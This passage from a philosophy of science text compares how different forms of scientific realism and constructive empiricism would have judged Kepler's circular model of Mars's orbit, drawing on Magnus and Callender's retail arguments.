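A realist who relied on novel success alone might have believed in the circle, since Kepler had not used eight of the twelve oppositions in fitting it. Most realists today would have waited, because astronomy did not yet have a mature theory of planetary motion. A selective realist would have believed only in the parts that the longitudes depended on, mainly the distance and direction from the Sun to the equant, which were right. A structural realist would have believed in the relation between time and longitude, which was very nearly right.

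Entity realists believe in things, such as electrons, that scientists can manipulate to produce other effects. Nobody could manipulate the orbit of Mars, so entity realists would not have believed any claim about its shape.

A constructive empiricist would have avoided any belief about unseen causes but could still have gone wrong. Accepting a theory as empirically adequate means believing it is right about everything observable, including the latitudes of Mars, which the model got wrong. Accuracy over one kind of observation is therefore not enough to justify even the modest belief that van Fraassen's view requires.

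Magnus and Callender distinguish wholesale arguments, which try to settle whether successful theories as a class are true, from retail arguments about particular things, such as Perrin's argument for the existence of molecules. They recommend retail arguments. For the model of Mars, the retail evidence was the planet's distance from the Sun, which Kepler calculated from its latitudes and found to disagree with the model.
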